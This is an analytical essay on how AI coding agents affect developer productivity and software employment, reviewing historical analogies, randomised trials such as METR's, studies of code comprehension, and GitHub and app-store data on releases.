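Programming tools have improved many times before. As O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* recounts, the first programmers connected physical circuits for each calculation. Their successors entered binary instructions by flipping switches, and later ones wrote in assembly language, which uses short words for a machine's operations. With languages such as Fortran and COBOL, most programmers no longer had to deal with those operations. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan estimates that each of many such waves raised productivity almost tenfold, while employment in software engineering grew roughly 10,000-fold.

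That factor is so large mainly because there were almost no programmers in 1950. By DeLong's figures, the United States had 80,000 coders in 1965, 500,000 programmers in 1995, and 2.5 million programmers and developers in 2025. So the combined workforce grew about sixfold in the first 30 years and fivefold in the next 30. Raymond and Dillon reproduce the government's lower counts for 2025. Even on those counts, the total has grown more than threefold since 1995, if DeLong's figure for that year is about right.

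The shift from programmers to developers is at least as relevant to AI as the growth in the total. In 1995, DeLong writes, programmers spent their days managing memory, worrying that the database would lock and working around the quirks of their tools. Developers in 2025 choose ready-made services for payments, maps or identity checks and connect them. Better tools took over much of the older work, and the number of people in the narrower job of programmer halved to 250,000, while the broader job of developer grew by far more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern to continue.

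However, the record can't show how much of the growth came from better programming tools, because computers became vastly cheaper over the same decades, giving many more businesses something to run software on. Agents make software cheaper to write, but offices already have computers.

### Occupations that shrank

Farming is the usual counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it differs because people can eat only so much, and that even a 25% increase in calories was enough to cause an obesity epidemic. The history of productivity supports them, since rapid productivity growth does not explain why agriculture's share of employment fell. Bessen cites estimates that output per worker in American corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3% to 2.6% a year in the second half of the nineteenth century. Productivity in cotton and steel grew faster, at about 3% a year, yet those industries hired rapidly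 while agriculture's share of employment fell.

Drafting is closer to software. Drafters drew detailed plans of what engineers and architects had designed, much as programmers write the code for what developers have designed. From the 1980s, computer-aided design automated a lot of the drawing and let designers do more of it themselves. Drafters still exist, but their skill is worth less than it was. If software follows this path, the people at risk are those who mostly turn other people's designs into code, including many with "developer" in their job title.

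Part of the software industry could decline as the telegraph did if people stopped buying programs and asked an agent for the result instead. A small company might have an agent work out this month's wages without owning a payroll program. Demand for payroll software would then fall even though companies needed payroll done as much as before.

Narayanan prefers the example of bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. The number of tellers has since fallen as customers have moved to banking by phone, so their history resembles that of the textile workers. Employment of translators is harder to explain under the rival claim. Narayanan says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has been roughly stable.

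Demand for business software today looks more like demand for cloth when that industry was growing than like demand for food, because firms still do so much by hand. Drafting is the better guide to what happens inside the occupation. Neither comparison helps much with a tool that also makes decisions. A Fortran compiler translated what the programmer had written and left every choice about the program's purpose to people, but an agent that finds a gap in its instructions can choose how to fill it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* raises the broader objection that people could move to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what is left for them if machines take over mental work too. Bessen's history shows that employment can grow while people are still needed, but it can't show how long they will be needed, because automation since 1950 has almost always been partial.

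### Lawyers and accountants who build their own

Demand for software could rise sharply without raising demand for engineers if other people build it. On this view, a lawyer with an AI agent would make better legal software than an engineer who doesn't know the law. Narayanan and Kapoor bet against this, partly because old programming languages raised the same hope. fffej recalls that COBOL was sold as reading like English, so managers would write the programs themselves. Sellers of no-code tools, which let users assemble programs from ready-made blocks, later made much the same promise.

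Narayanan and Kapoor write that "it never happened", but DeLong's account suggests that it partly did. Workers who aren't classed as programmers, such as accountants who build elaborate spreadsheets, now do a huge amount of what people would once have called programming. The number of professional programmers still grew fivefold, so amateurs can take over a lot of the work without shrinking the profession if total demand grows fast enough.

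The two authors also concede that the distinction may be semantic. They say people will spend more time getting computers to do new things, whether or not anyone calls this software engineering. That may be a sufficient answer for a society worried about having enough work, but not for engineers. An accountant who spends two days a week directing agents still counts as one accountant in the statistics, and the firm may have no reason to hire a developer.

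Where software gets built could affect demand for engineers. Most software engineers already work outside software companies, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and some investors are buying dental and accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, with engineers on the staff. Narayanan speculates that development may move into the organisations that use the software. An engineer who works beside accountants could then build what they need, but the accountants could also build it themselves.

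Whether an engineer does the work probably depends on how many people rely on the software. Suppose an accountant has an agent write a small program that matches a client's bank payments to invoices. Nobody would have paid an engineer to build it, so no engineer loses work. But if 30 colleagues are using it for every client a year later, and it starts to miscount refunds while the accountant is on holiday, the firm has a good reason to want an engineer.

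In Bessen's account of cloth, as the price fell, people bought it for uses they valued less and less. The same is likely to be true of software, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that people are creating one-off utilities that were never worth making before. Such programs are the least likely to justify an engineer's salary. As software gets cheaper, demand for it could therefore rise sharply while demand for engineers rises much less, unless enough of these small programs grow into systems that other people depend on.

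## Controlled experiments with developers

How many engineers a firm needs depends first on how much work AI saves them. Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't is a poor way to measure this, because keen programmers may adopt new tools first, and people may use AI only for the tasks it suits. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which developers get the tool, or which tasks they may use it for. The groups then differ in skill, motivation and task difficulty only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the trial grows. If the gap in results is too large for chance to explain, the tool probably caused it.

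Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the people and tasks in the trial. They may not be typical of other developers and their work, and this has become the main difficulty in testing newer tools.

### Autocomplete in 2022 and 2023

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available, and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. All had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They earned more if they finished faster, and timing ended when their code passed 12 tests. Among those who finished, the Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89%.

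*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials in more realistic settings: Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, equivalent to spending about 21% less time on each. The standard error was 10.3 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more in both this study and the freelance trial.

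The estimate is so imprecise partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues had to work out the effect on users from the difference between the groups. If 40% of a group use a tool and the whole group's output rises by 10%, the gain per user is 25%, but the calculation magnifies random noise by the same factor. The control group at Microsoft then asked for Copilot too, and the trial ended early. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial, with cautious assumptions about who had used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

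### The slowdown in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) raised two objections to earlier trials. A toy web server is unlike most software work, and the model had probably seen much similar code in training. Counting pull requests can also mislead, because a developer with AI may split the same work into more of them. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial that avoids both problems.

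The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They recorded their screens and reported their own times. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available.

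Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39% and those in machine learning 38%, although METR offered to pay them for accuracy.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones and went wrong only about AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have felt like working faster. Developers can also underestimate the benefit. The freelancers in the 2022 trial guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, when it had cut their time by more than half. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35%. Developers' sense of their own speed can therefore be wrong in either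 direction, which weakens any survey that asks them how much time AI saves.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left AI little to add. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in them.
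- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- It lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay.

The evidence was unclear for ten other possible explanations for the slowdown. For example, AI may have led developers to do more than a task required, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use it. But those who reported doing extra work slowed down less. Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models. They had too few developers to test the explanations separately, and they call this part of the analysis speculative.

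The last two of the five fit the three-layer argument fairly well. AI wrote the code quickly, but developers then had to check it against requirements that existed only in their heads. The trial can't show how much of this was a lasting feature of software work and how much was due to the models of the time.

### METR's second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

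| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so the results alone don't establish a speed-up. METR still thinks that AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speed-up are too low because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided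 tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

The choice of tasks to submit can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, even if METR randomly decides which of them can be done with AI. But the larger figure may overstate the saving, because without AI the developer might never have spent 40 hours on the other two tasks. Some participants told METR that they chose different kinds of work now that they had agents.

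The tasks that developers did submit show signs of the same pattern. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speed-up on the withheld tasks would presumably be larger still.

Task times also became unreliable, because developers running several agents, or doing something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers never finished tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants can't choose, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop people from withholding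 tasks but would make recruitment even harder.

The refusals show how much developers value AI, but not how much time it saves. In the first trial, developers also tended to keep using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down. METR's interviews suggest the change happened mainly because developers expected AI to speed them up more, and such expectations had been badly wrong only a year earlier.

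Even so, the 19% slowdown was measured with tools that few developers would still choose in late 2026, so it is no longer evidence about whether current tools could replace them. Unreliability and trouble with large projects were weaknesses of particular models, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better ones might soon produce a speed-up in the same setting. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that models had already become strikingly more capable since February 2025. Within a year, METR's central estimate for returning developers had changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, and models have improved much more since then.

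### Trials of coding agents

Assigning fixed tasks avoids the problem of withheld work but makes a study less realistic. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company behind the agent OpenHands, gave realistic tasks to 20 experienced Copilot users who had never worked with agents. Each person used both tools, in random order. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, they completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02), and a correct solution took roughly half as much effort with the agent. The study compared the agent with autocomplete, not with unaided work. Some tasks were completed only with the agent, so the gain came partly from making work possible, not just from making it faster.

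A larger comparison of newer tools took place in July and August 2026. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, an entry in a registry of social-science trials, describes a one-day test with employees of a major Indian IT services firm. Participants worked through two blocks of seven programming tasks, each block lasting three and a half hours. The tasks added features to an internal application whose source code had never been online, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers graded the code with hidden tests, which made it harder to pass with code that didn't work. They randomly assigned people to one of three groups: no AI, Copilot with only Anthropic's Claude Haiku model, or Copilot with the stronger Sonnet and Opus models as well.

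This design is especially useful because it compares two levels of AI. Most trials compare AI with no AI, so they can't test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better models alone will change little. If the group with stronger models did much better than the group with Haiku, better models would still be increasing the number of features developers finish. If the two groups did equally well, something other than the model would be the constraint. Neither outcome would settle the wider argument, because the trial covers executing but leaves out most of deciding and delivering. Somebody else specified the participants' tasks, and hidden tests determined whether the work was good enough.

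### Whether developers understand the code

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for keeping engineers depends on having people who understand what agents produce. Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI hinders that understanding in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They worked at or with Anthropic, which sells coding agents and so has no obvious interest in finding harm.

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half of them had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. After up to 35 minutes on two tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01) and hadn't been significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because they ran into more errors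 and had to fix them themselves.

How people used the assistant may matter as much as whether they had it. Four participants only had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, which took 22 minutes, and they scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the more curious may have chosen the methods with higher scores. But if the pattern holds, developers can use AI and still understand the code by spending a few more minutes.

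Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In a pilot, 35% of participants in the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers explicitly warned them not to. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The agent users built more accurate games and finished sooner, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did little better than the rest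 at this, even though they started from better code. The analysis suggests that their weaker understanding cancelled out most of that advantage.

Students who used the chatbot built better games if they already knew more about web development. This knowledge made no detectable difference to the games built with the agent, but it still predicted how well the agent users understood their code. An employer who judged the agent users by their finished games would therefore learn little about who could repair the code. Most agent users liked the tool, though they recognised that they understood less.

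*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compares the time saved by using AI with the understanding lost. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each completed one small Java task by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing any code for it. The researchers then planted errors in the participants' code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

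| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Writing the code had taken 14.5 minutes with AI and 24.7 without, so AI saved about ten minutes but added half a minute of searching and a few missed errors. That tradeoff is worthwhile for code that nobody will touch again. In a payroll program that engineers will change for fifteen years, the extra searching and missed errors recur with each change, and the engineers remember less of the code over time. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". The participants were searching a single short method soon after writing it, and those who noticed no real difference said they would expect one in a larger program.

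Oertel and colleagues, however, cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension. All three of the 2026 trials also used models far weaker than the best agents of late 2026; Oertel and colleagues used one small enough to run on their own machines. This is a weaker objection to the trials' findings than to the 2025 slowdown, because a better model avoids many of the errors that once wasted developers' time but also gives them less reason to work through the code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be larger with agents than with their chat assistant, because people have to think even less about what to ask.

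The trials took AI away before testing people. This is the right test for engineers who must notice when an agent is wrong, but it is too strict for those who can ask a second agent to check the first.

### From time per task to jobs

Randomising tasks or developers leaves the rest of the firm unchanged. If one developer on a team of ten gets an agent and opens twice as many pull requests, colleagues can probably handle the extra reviews. If all ten do, the reviews may pile up, and the trial would then overstate the team's gain. Trials can also understate the gains, because firms may get more from agents once they have reorganised around them, and the longest of the Copilot trials lasted only eight months before the control group got access.

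Even if we knew exactly how much time agents save, we couldn't tell whether employment will rise or fall, because that also depends on the price elasticity of demand. If agents saved 18% of all an engineer's time, METR's estimate for its returning developers, and wages were the only cost, employment would fall by about 9% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 10% at 1.5.

To measure the effect on hiring directly, researchers would have to randomise whole firms and follow them for years. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot and hiring came closest, but it mostly predates agents. A proper trial of agents would need firms that agreed to go without them long enough for their hiring plans to change. This would be hard to arrange, because many developers won't give up agents even for a few tasks paid at $50 an hour.

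## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Trials measure how fast developers finish tasks, but customers benefit only once the code has been reviewed and released. To see how much of the extra code is released, researchers study the records that developers leave on GitHub and in their coding tools. These records cover far more people than a trial can, but those people chose whether to use AI, so researchers have to estimate what they would have produced without it.

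In the largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues examined more than 100,000 developers who took up AI tools between 2022 and 2025. They estimate that the tools together multiplied the lines of code these developers changed by about 17, but releases by only 1.3. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this gap as strong evidence that people are still the bottleneck. They are probably right, although neither number measures exactly what it appears to.

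### Comparing adopters with the previous year

To find out when each developer started using a tool, Demirer and colleagues combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot and when. For autocomplete, they used the start date of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when the subscription included no other AI tool. For Claude Code, they used the first time a developer changed a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent. Async agents were easier to identify because their pull requests carry a recognisable author or label.

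They then paired each adopter with a developer who had never visibly used any of the tools. The match had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier (or in the same week, for tools they dated from Microsoft's data) and had made a similar number of commits over the previous eleven weeks. For example, they would pair somebody who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025 with somebody who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had been about as busy in the weeks before.

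The comparison uses data from a year earlier to deal with hidden use of AI. By 2025, many developers whose public work showed no trace of AI were probably using it privately, so a comparison with them would have missed part of the effect. The drawback is that anything else that sped developers up during 2025 but not during 2024 looks like an effect of the tools.

The researchers divided each person's weekly output by that person's average before adoption, then subtracted the same figure for the match. Their main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over.

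### From 17 times the code to 1.3 times the releases

The effect mostly shrinks on the way from writing code to releasing it:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
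| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the percentages for the three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues didn't follow one group of people from before autocomplete to after async agents. If the people who took up agents were already using autocomplete, it would make more sense to multiply the effects than to add them. Multiplying gives 49 times the lines of code but still 1.3 times the releases, so the choice of method affects the figure for releases much less than the figure for lines of code.

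In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare an eightfold rise in lines of code with a 30% rise in releases, but the two figures come from different columns. The eightfold rise (741% more, or 8.4 times as much) is the effect of sync agents alone, which raised releases by 20%. The 30% is the effect of all the tools together, which raised lines of code seventeenfold. Both correct comparisons show a wider gap than the one they report, so the mistake understates their case.

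There is no separate estimate of async agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't publish releases themselves and the researchers couldn't separate an agent's contribution to a release from its user's. Many of the developers behind the 20% figure also used async agents, so it probably includes some of the agents' contribution. The figure also averages very different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who took up Claude Code and by 38% among those who took up GitHub's async agent, but hardly at all among users of Codex or GitHub's sync agent. Differences between the tools, or between the people who chose them, may explain the gap.

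What counts as a release matters too. For each week, Demirer and colleagues listed the projects that a developer had contributed to in the past twelve weeks, and counted how many of them had published at least one release that week. A project that published five releases in a week therefore counted once, and a release that a colleague prepared counted as well. Since users of sync agents were working on 26% more projects, a 20% rise in releases is roughly what they would have seen if each project had gone on releasing as often as before. (The comparison is loose, because the two figures come from different sets of developers.)

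The release figure also leaves out developers whose projects had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Only 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 developers who adopted Claude Code remain. The figure therefore misses people who finished and published their first program with an agent's help, though agents may make the biggest difference for them.

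### Whether the tools caused the rise

People often try a new tool when they are starting something new, a time when they would have been busier than usual anyway. To measure this effect, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers who took up either one had a burst of activity that faded within about five weeks. After 21 to 30 weeks, Docker users were making 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for users of sync agents. The 14% rise for GitHub Pro was too small to distinguish from chance.

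Other checks suggest that the tools raised coding activity. Adopters and their matches had similar trends in activity before adoption. Among the first users of Claude Code, the effect on commits jumped when Anthropic released a much better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Copilot's early users showed no such rise during 2022, when its model didn't change. The estimates for autocomplete are also roughly in line with the company trials that Cui and colleagues combined, which found 26% more pull requests. The GitHub records show 36% more commits but only 11% more pull requests, and both figures fall within the trials' margin of error.

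The checks give much weaker support to the estimates for releases. Docker users had 12% more releases, compared with 10% more for autocomplete users and 20% more for sync agent users. If the Docker increase came entirely from people being busy, the true effect of sync agents on releases might be as low as 8%. That figure is probably too low, because Docker is meant to make software easier to ship and may well have done so.

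Docker's gains shrink from stage to stage much as autocomplete's do. Docker users changed 183% more lines of code, made 23% more commits and had 12% more releases, compared with 228%, 36% and 10% for autocomplete. Human bottlenecks may limit the gains from any tool, or lines of code may just be a much more volatile measure than releases and so exaggerate every change in activity. The shrinking gains alone don't show which explanation is right.

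The averages are also a poor guide to what a busy professional gains, because each developer counts equally, however little they produce. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Demirer and colleagues addressed this by dividing developers into ten equal groups for each measure, from the least to the most active, and estimating the effect of sync agents in each:

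| Group | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active tenth | +13,109% | +1,285% | +59% |
| Fifth tenth | +220% | +91% | +35% |
| Sixth tenth | +131% | +66% | +19% |
| Most active tenth | −3% | +12% | −1% |

The people who already produced the most got little from the agents at any stage. This matters for jobs, since a firm can't do without several engineers just because occasional programmers now produce more. But the figures cover only public projects, so some people in the lower groups may be busy full-time engineers who show little activity on GitHub because their employers keep their code private.

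### Why more code stops helping

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage combines two inputs. One is the work that arrives from the stage below, such as new code. The other is the effort that goes into this stage, such as checking the code and fitting it into the program. Suppose the incoming work becomes *A* times as large while the effort stays the same. The stage's output is then multiplied by

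[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on incoming work. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in incoming work raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra incoming work can make up for a lack of effort at this stage. This σ is narrower than the earlier one, which described how easily AI replaces engineers altogether.

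If θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, for example, then ρ is −3. Sync agents multiply the code by 8.4, and 8.4^(−3) is about 0.0017. The expression in brackets is then 0.5008, and raising it to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26. So 8.4 times as much code raises the next stage's output by only 26%. An infinite amount of code would reduce the 0.0017 to zero, which would change the result only in the third decimal place.

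When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to *A*^θ, and the results are very different:

| Incoming code multiplied by | Output of next stage if σ = 0.25 | Output of next stage if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 times | 1.4 times |
| 8.4 | 1.26 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| Infinity | 1.26 times | no limit |

With the low value of σ, doubling the code achieves most of what any amount of code could. A reviewer with more proposals to choose from can pick better ones and never has to wait for work, but still has limited hours to read them. With σ = 1, enough code can always make up for the missing hours. That is hard to believe for software such as a payroll program if nobody has checked it.

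The estimate of 0.25 is based on autocomplete alone. Demirer and colleagues chose autocomplete because it helps only with writing code, so any gain further along must have passed through the human stages. The values of σ and θ that best reproduced the results for the five later stages were about 0.25 and 0.75. With this higher θ, the ceiling for a single stage is 59%. But code has to pass through five stages to become a release, and the ceiling gets lower at each, so that by the last stage even infinite code raises releases by less than 10%.

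This rough calculation assumes that σ and θ are the same at every stage, and it fits two numbers to five results for a tool from 2022. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the evidence only suggestive. Docker users show a similar pattern, so some of what looks like human bottlenecks in the model may come from how GitHub activity is counted.

### When the ceiling lifts

Agents have already exceeded this limit. If sync agents only wrote code, the fitted model would predict about 32% more commits and 9% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found increases of 109% and 20%. They think agents do better because they also help at later stages, for example by editing several files together or summarising changes for a reviewer. Async agents also open pull requests themselves, which may be why they raise pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%.

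The ceiling exists because the formula holds the effort at each later stage fixed. If better tools let the reviewers in the first illustration check twice as much per hour, the ceiling doubles from 1.26 to 2.52 times the original output. If AI output needs no human review, effort at that stage is no longer scarce. A firm can then buy more of both code and checking, and output grows in proportion to them, however low σ is. A low σ means that code and checking have to grow together, whether people or machines do the checking.

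However, even one stage that still needs people limits the whole process. If agents write, test and merge every change to the payroll program but the payroll manager has to approve each release, the number of releases can increase only as fast as the number of approvals.

People can also raise the ceiling without better AI by moving the hours they save on coding to the stages that need them. The formula leaves this out because the full calculation has no neat solution, and Demirer and colleagues call the omission a significant simplification. *More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) provides some evidence that developers do shift their effort, concluding that agents move them from implementing towards deciding what to build.

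The study therefore supports only part of the normal-technology argument. It fits the claim that deciding and delivering limited what developers released up to early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor add that better models alone won't remove these limits, but Demirer and colleagues don't go that far. They write that the bottleneck is moving further along the process as AI improves and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. They say how far it narrows depends on what later models can do and how widely the tools spread. The jump after Opus 4.5 shows that better models still had a large effect on commits in late 2025, but Demirer and colleagues report no comparable series for releases.

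### More new apps, no more use of them

If agents help individual developers this much, total output should rise too, and to some extent it has. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of all commits to public GitHub projects. The number of merged pull requests had grown steadily since 2019, and from early 2025 it climbed well above that trend. The number of new projects followed the same pattern, but rose less sharply.

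App stores offer a better view of finished products. Demirer and colleagues counted new arrivals in four of them:

| Store | Before agents | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month | about 100,000 a month |
| Google Play | 42,000 a month in January 2025, after years of decline | about 60,000 a month |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 new extensions a month in 2023 | about 13,000 a month |
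| SourceForge | a few hundred new projects a month at most | no acceleration |

Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common. Extensions are small programs that add a feature to a web browser, so earlier AI tools may have been good enough to build them.

To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They could do this for every store except SourceForge. The totals stayed roughly flat for Google and for Apple, even though the number of new apps on Apple's store had doubled. They fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling. These figures cover only new apps, so they don't show whether people used older apps more because AI had improved them.

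A growing share of the new apps found almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps didn't benefit even consumers with unusual tastes, because an app that suited some people well would have reached at least a small audience.

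That conclusion is too strong. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but the number of apps with a small audience still goes up if launches rise by more than half. For example, 21% of 40,000 launches is 8,400 apps, while 14% of 100,000 is 14,000. Launches had risen by that much by spring 2026, so unless the share has since fallen a lot further, more apps are finding a few users than before. Some of those users may be much better served, which a count of ratings wouldn't show.

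Demirer and colleagues can't tell why total use stayed flat. Perhaps the extra apps are worse, because their makers can now publish them without the testing and polishing that would make people want them. Or perhaps the apps are no worse, but people have limited time for them and find new ones through the same crowded search pages. Use may also rise later, since agents had been common for barely a year. Of these explanations, only poor quality would point to a bottleneck in making software. A shortage of attention would limit demand for consumer apps and for the engineers who build them, however good agents became at testing and polishing.

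### What a release count leaves out

Much of the software that engineers are paid to build appears in neither the GitHub records nor the app stores. Demirer and colleagues had no data on the output of private projects. According to GitHub's internal figures for November 2025, their method would identify only 24% of the people who used GitHub's async agent, because the rest used it only on private code. Among the developers it does identify, 73% of agent use was on public projects. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about people who work in public than about programmers at a bank, for whom it provides little.

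The study counts releases but doesn't measure how much each one contains. Suppose a company publishes a new version of its payroll program every month. Agents might help its engineers put twelve improvements into each version instead of four, but the number of releases would stay the same. Many online services don't publish numbered versions and instead update the program whenever a change is ready. In both cases, the release count would miss an increase in output. It can also overstate output if developers with agents publish more versions that each contain less.

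Lines of code, by contrast, can overstate the rise in useful software, because agents tend to write longer code for the same job. The true rise probably lies between the two figures, 1.3 and 17, which is a wide range. Longer code has less effect on counts of commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues also checked whether developers with AI had merely split their work into smaller commits, and found that the average commit hadn't shrunk.

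Even the lowest of these figures would matter for jobs. If demand didn't grow, a 30% rise in useful output would let 77 engineers do the work of 100. The figures describe people who adopted agents in 2025, and the data end in March 2026. The best agents of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the 20% for sync agents is better evidence of how the process worked then than of how much agents add to software output now.

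### Records from inside companies

Organisations that use Cursor merged 39% more pull requests a week once its agent became the default way of generating code, according to *University of Chicago Study Reveals AI Agents Boost Developer Output by 39%*, which describes a study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar. The figure covers whole organisations, so unlike the results of most trials, it already reflects any review backlog that built up when everybody had an agent. Neither the number of merges that teams later reversed nor the number of bug fixes that followed merges rose substantially. But Sarkar counted merges, which come two stages before a release in the GitHub study.

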